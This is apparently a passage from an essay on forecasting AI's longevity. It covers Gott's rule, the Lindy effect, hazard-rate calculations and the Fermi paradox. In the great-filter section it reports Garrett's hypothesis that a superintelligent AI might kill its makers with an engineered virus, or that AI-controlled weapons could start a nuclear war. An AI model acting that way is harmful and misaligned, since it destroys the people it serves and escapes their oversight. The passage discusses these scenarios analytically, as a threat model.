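Gott also wouldn't use the rule at a wedding, because the guests have come to see a marriage begin. People who ask how long AI will last may be in a similar position, because they are asking in response to AI's recent gains in capability. Hardly anyone now asks whether writing will last. If people mostly wonder about a technology's future while it is young, the rule will tend to predict too short a life for the technologies they ask about.

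### Caves's objection

In a 2008 follow-up to his first critique, Caves argues that Gott's reasoning works only when we don't know how old the thing is. If we pick dogs without regard to age, about half will be in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't give a 14-year-old dog a 50 per cent chance of reaching 28. Once we know a dog's age, we should start from what we already believed about how long dogs live and rule out the lifespans it has exceeded.

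For AI, let S(x) be the chance, judged in advance, that it would last at least x years. Then:

chance of lasting at least t more years = S(T + t)/S(T)

This equals Gott's T/(T + t) only if S(x) is proportional to 1/x. In that case, something that has lasted a year is as likely to reach two years as something that has lasted a million years is to reach two million. Caves thinks this is reasonable only for things with no identifiable time scale.

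In 1999 he tried to settle the matter with a bet. He listed 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department, six of them over ten years old. For each of those six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott refused, and all six dogs were dead by mid-2008. Gott replied that the rule applies to a random dog, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. He expected the 95 per cent range to be right for at least 22 of the 24.

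Both are right about the dogs, but Caves's point matters more for AI, since we want a forecast for one technology whose age we know. Gott's best defence is that no one has records of how long other AIs lasted, just as no one has records for other intelligent species. He says he uses a vague starting assumption because he doesn't know the time scale, though one may exist. For AI, however, several time scales are at least roughly known. Chips wear out over decades, populations could halve in 30 to 120 years, and forecasts of when AI might maintain itself range from five years to never. These don't give a precise forecast, but they are better evidence than AI's age.

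### The Lindy effect and hazard rates

Gott's rule is closely related to the *Lindy effect*, the tendency of things that have already lasted a long time to last a long time in future. Cook (2012), in *the lindy effect*, explains it with hazard rates, the chance per year that something that still exists will end. A person's hazard rate rises with age and a radioactive atom's stays constant, but Cook argues that a technology's falls. Under Gott's rule, the hazard rate is 1 divided by the thing's age, so AI's would be about 1.4 per cent a year now and 0.27 per cent if it survived another 300 years.

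According to *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023), the effect also arises when a technology's hazard rate is constant, or even rising, as long as we are unsure how high it is. The technology's survival is then evidence that the rate was low all along.

Gott's rule follows if AI has a constant hazard rate h and we start by treating every value of h from zero upwards as equally likely. For a given h, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−hT). Integrating this over all values of h gives 1/T, and the same integral for T + t years gives 1/(T + t). Dividing the second by the first gives T/(T + t), the chance that AI lasts another t years after surviving T.

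So we can get Gott's rule without assuming that we live at a random moment, but we have to assume something else. Treating every rate as equally likely makes a hazard rate between 10 and 20 per cent a year a hundred times as likely as one between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. We could instead treat each tenfold range of rates as equally likely, and the forecast would be much more optimistic:

| Assumption about AI, given that it has lasted 70 years | Chance of 300 more years | Chance of 1,000 more years |
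|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate of 1 in 70 a year | 1.4% | Almost 0 |
| Lindy effect, with an average of 70 years left | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Lindy effect, with a median of 70 years left (Gott's rule) | 19% | 6.5% |
| Constant but unknown rate, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 40% |
| Constant but unknown rate, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1 million | 81% | 70% |

Somebody who agrees with Kelly that tools almost never vanish would choose the last row or something more optimistic. AI's seventy years of survival are good evidence against a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, but they don't show which row is right, because AI would very probably have lasted this long whether the yearly rate was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million. For most of that time AI was also a small research field, so its survival is weak evidence about the dangers to a worldwide industry that depends on a few chipmakers.

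With enough data, researchers could check which pattern technologies follow. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) describes a simple test for species. If the hazard rate is constant, the number of survivors falls along a straight line when only the vertical axis of the graph is logarithmic. If survival improves with age as the Lindy effect describes, the line is straight when both axes are logarithmic. A fair test for technologies would need a list that includes forgotten ones, and nobody has such a list. Ord notes that experiments have confirmed the Lindy effect for some categories of things and not for others.

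### Garrett's great filter

Finding other civilisations would give us the best evidence of how long AI lasts. Astronomers have searched for about sixty years for *technosignatures*, signs of technology such as radio signals or the waste heat of enormous structures, and have found none. The Galaxy is billions of years old, and machines could cross it in a small fraction of that time. If civilisations often built machines that lasted and spread, we might expect to see them. The puzzle of why we don't is called the Fermi paradox.

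*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) suggests that AI is the reason space is silent. Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, argues that AI advances much faster than space travel, so a civilisation would face dangerous AI while all its people still lived on one planet. Rival groups might give AI control of weapons and start a nuclear war, or a superintelligent AI might kill its makers with an engineered virus. Garrett concludes that technical civilisations typically last only 100 to 200 years.

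He checks this against the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that are sending out radio signals (N):

N = rate of star formation × fraction of stars with planets × suitable planets per system × fraction where life arises × fraction where intelligence arises × fraction that develop technology × L

Here L is how long such a civilisation keeps signalling. Garrett takes the product of the first three factors to be about 0.1 a year and, optimistically, the product of the next three to be 0.1. N is then about 0.01L, so a lifetime of 100 to 200 years would mean one or two civilisations in the whole Galaxy, which we could easily miss.

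The silence is consistent with short lifetimes, but it could also mean that few civilisations ever arise. Garrett notes that biologists often put the chances of life and intelligence many orders of magnitude lower. If those three factors multiplied to one in a billion, the Galaxy would contain only 0.1 civilisations on average even if each lasted a billion years. In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) derive a limit on lifetimes that depends on how common intelligent life is. Under their most optimistic assumptions about this, the limit is about 5,000 years, and they stress that it is an upper limit rather than a prediction.

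Another problem with Garrett's argument is that his filter explains the absence of alien AI only if AI usually dies along with its makers. A nuclear war could end both, and so could an AI that killed its makers before it could maintain itself. But a self-sufficient AI that killed its makers would still exist, and Garrett himself says that such machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the Galaxy.

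### Other explanations for the silence

*AI rarely arises.* In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the paradox comes from putting single best guesses into the Drake equation when the true values are extremely uncertain. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the Galaxy has a million civilisations and a 50 per cent chance that it has only ours. The average is about 500,000, which makes the silence look astonishing, even though there is a 50 per cent chance that we are alone. When they account for realistic uncertainty, they find a substantial chance that there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe. If there is none, we cannot learn from the silence how long AI lasts.

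**AI does not expand, or does so invisibly.** *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) proposes that technology has fairly modest limits, which could leave civilisations with little reason to explore the Galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes a suggestion that rational AI would stay at home because it lacks the human desire for prestige, arguing that what is rational depends on an AI's goals. An AI that wanted to preserve life or knowledge would have good reason to send out probes and archives, though it could do so quietly. Either way, AI could last for a very long time without our noticing.

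*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) is less convincing. It argues that civilisations die out as their populations shrink, and that machines don't take over because they never become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. But a probe doesn't have to be conscious to build copies of itself.

Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, now offers a version of this explanation himself. Suppose our instruments can detect technology only between a lower level Kmin and an upper level Kmax, and a civilisation's technology grows exponentially at a rate α. It is then detectable for:

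time = ln(Kmax/Kmin)/α

If Kmax is a million times Kmin, a civilisation whose technology doubles every 25 years is detectable for about 500 years. If its technology doubles every five years, Garrett's figure for the early AI era, it is detectable for about 100 years. For machine civilisations growing faster still, he gives less than 20 years. After that, they might survive for millions of years using technology we wouldn't recognise. But machines that use a lot of energy must give off waste heat whatever their technology, so Garrett recommends searching for that heat.

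One possible explanation for the silence is that we have not looked enough. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, calculated how much of the possible range of radio signals several large searches had covered, counting eight dimensions such as direction, frequency and signal strength. The fraction was similar to the volume of a large hot tub or small swimming pool compared with that of the Earth's oceans. Such limited coverage is a good explanation for missing a radio beacon, but a weaker one for missing machines that had rebuilt whole galaxies, because their heat should show up in infrared surveys.

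We may also see no expanding civilisation because the view from Earth isn't a fair sample of the universe. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), which Robin Hanson co-wrote, calls aliens "loud" if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy. Once they had filled a region, no new civilisation could arise there, so anyone who sees an empty sky must have appeared before they arrived.

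### How much the silence should change a forecast

Suppose that before looking at the sky, someone gives a 50 per cent chance that machine civilisations usually last and spread. If they usually don't, we would see nothing. If they do, we might still see nothing, with probability s, for any of the other reasons. After finding the sky silent, the chance that they usually last and spread is:

0.5s/(0.5s + 0.5) = s/(1 + s)

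If s is 90 per cent, the chance falls only to 47 per cent, and if s is 40 per cent, it falls to 29 per cent. If s were 10 per cent, the chance would fall to 9 per cent, but s can't be smaller than the chance that nobody else ever arose, which Sandberg and colleagues think is substantial.

Even this modest effect applies only to AI that lasts and spreads over very long distances. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so machines that lasted 3,000 years could reach less than half a per cent of its disc, even at the speed of light. The silence of space is therefore some evidence against lock-in that lasts millions of years and fills the Galaxy, but it is almost no evidence about whether AI will exist on Earth in the year 3000.

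### Earth's technology in a thousand years

The ten futures for the year 3000 that Blanco and colleagues simulated come from an earlier paper by Jacob Haqq-Misra, George Profitiliotis and Ravi Kopparapu (2024), who wanted varied examples of what a distant technological planet might look like. They listed 16 combinations of economy, politics and society and 360 combinations of technological features, which gave 5,760 possible worlds. They then removed the inconsistent ones, such as a single ruler over a society without hierarchy, and merged similar ones until ten were left. They used Anthropic's Claude to draft descriptions and suggest arguments, and corrected its mistakes.

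AI's fate varies widely across these futures. In "Deus Ex Machina", sentient AI leaves Earth and builds enormous structures across the solar system. In "Out of Eden", opponents of technology restore Earth to a pristine state while its supporters, with autonomous machines, expand through space. "Ouroboros" is a cycle of growth and collapse in which a small elite takes power after an AI catastrophe. AI has presumably disappeared in "Living with the Land", where people live by subsistence with simple tools, and in "Restoration", where people have lost advanced technology in a collapse.

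Haqq-Misra and colleagues give no probabilities, and they excluded human extinction from the start, so their work doesn't show that AI has a 20 per cent chance of disappearing by 3000. The simulation by Blanco and colleagues doesn't supply probabilities either. Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run, including "Deus Ex Machina", which lasted about 690 years on average before its first collapse. That figure follows almost directly from their inputs, since they gave this future 900 units of resources and had it use 1.3 a year.

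The scenarios are more informative about what we could miss. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev calculated in 1964 that if energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, it would equal the Sun's whole output in 3,200 years and that of 100 billion stars in 5,800. The second figure is impossible because light would take far longer than 5,800 years to reach that many stars. Only one of the ten scenarios grows fast enough to lead to expansion between the stars. In three, including both in which machines spread across the solar system, Earth's air looks just as it did before farming began, so an astronomer who studied only the air would find no sign of the machines.
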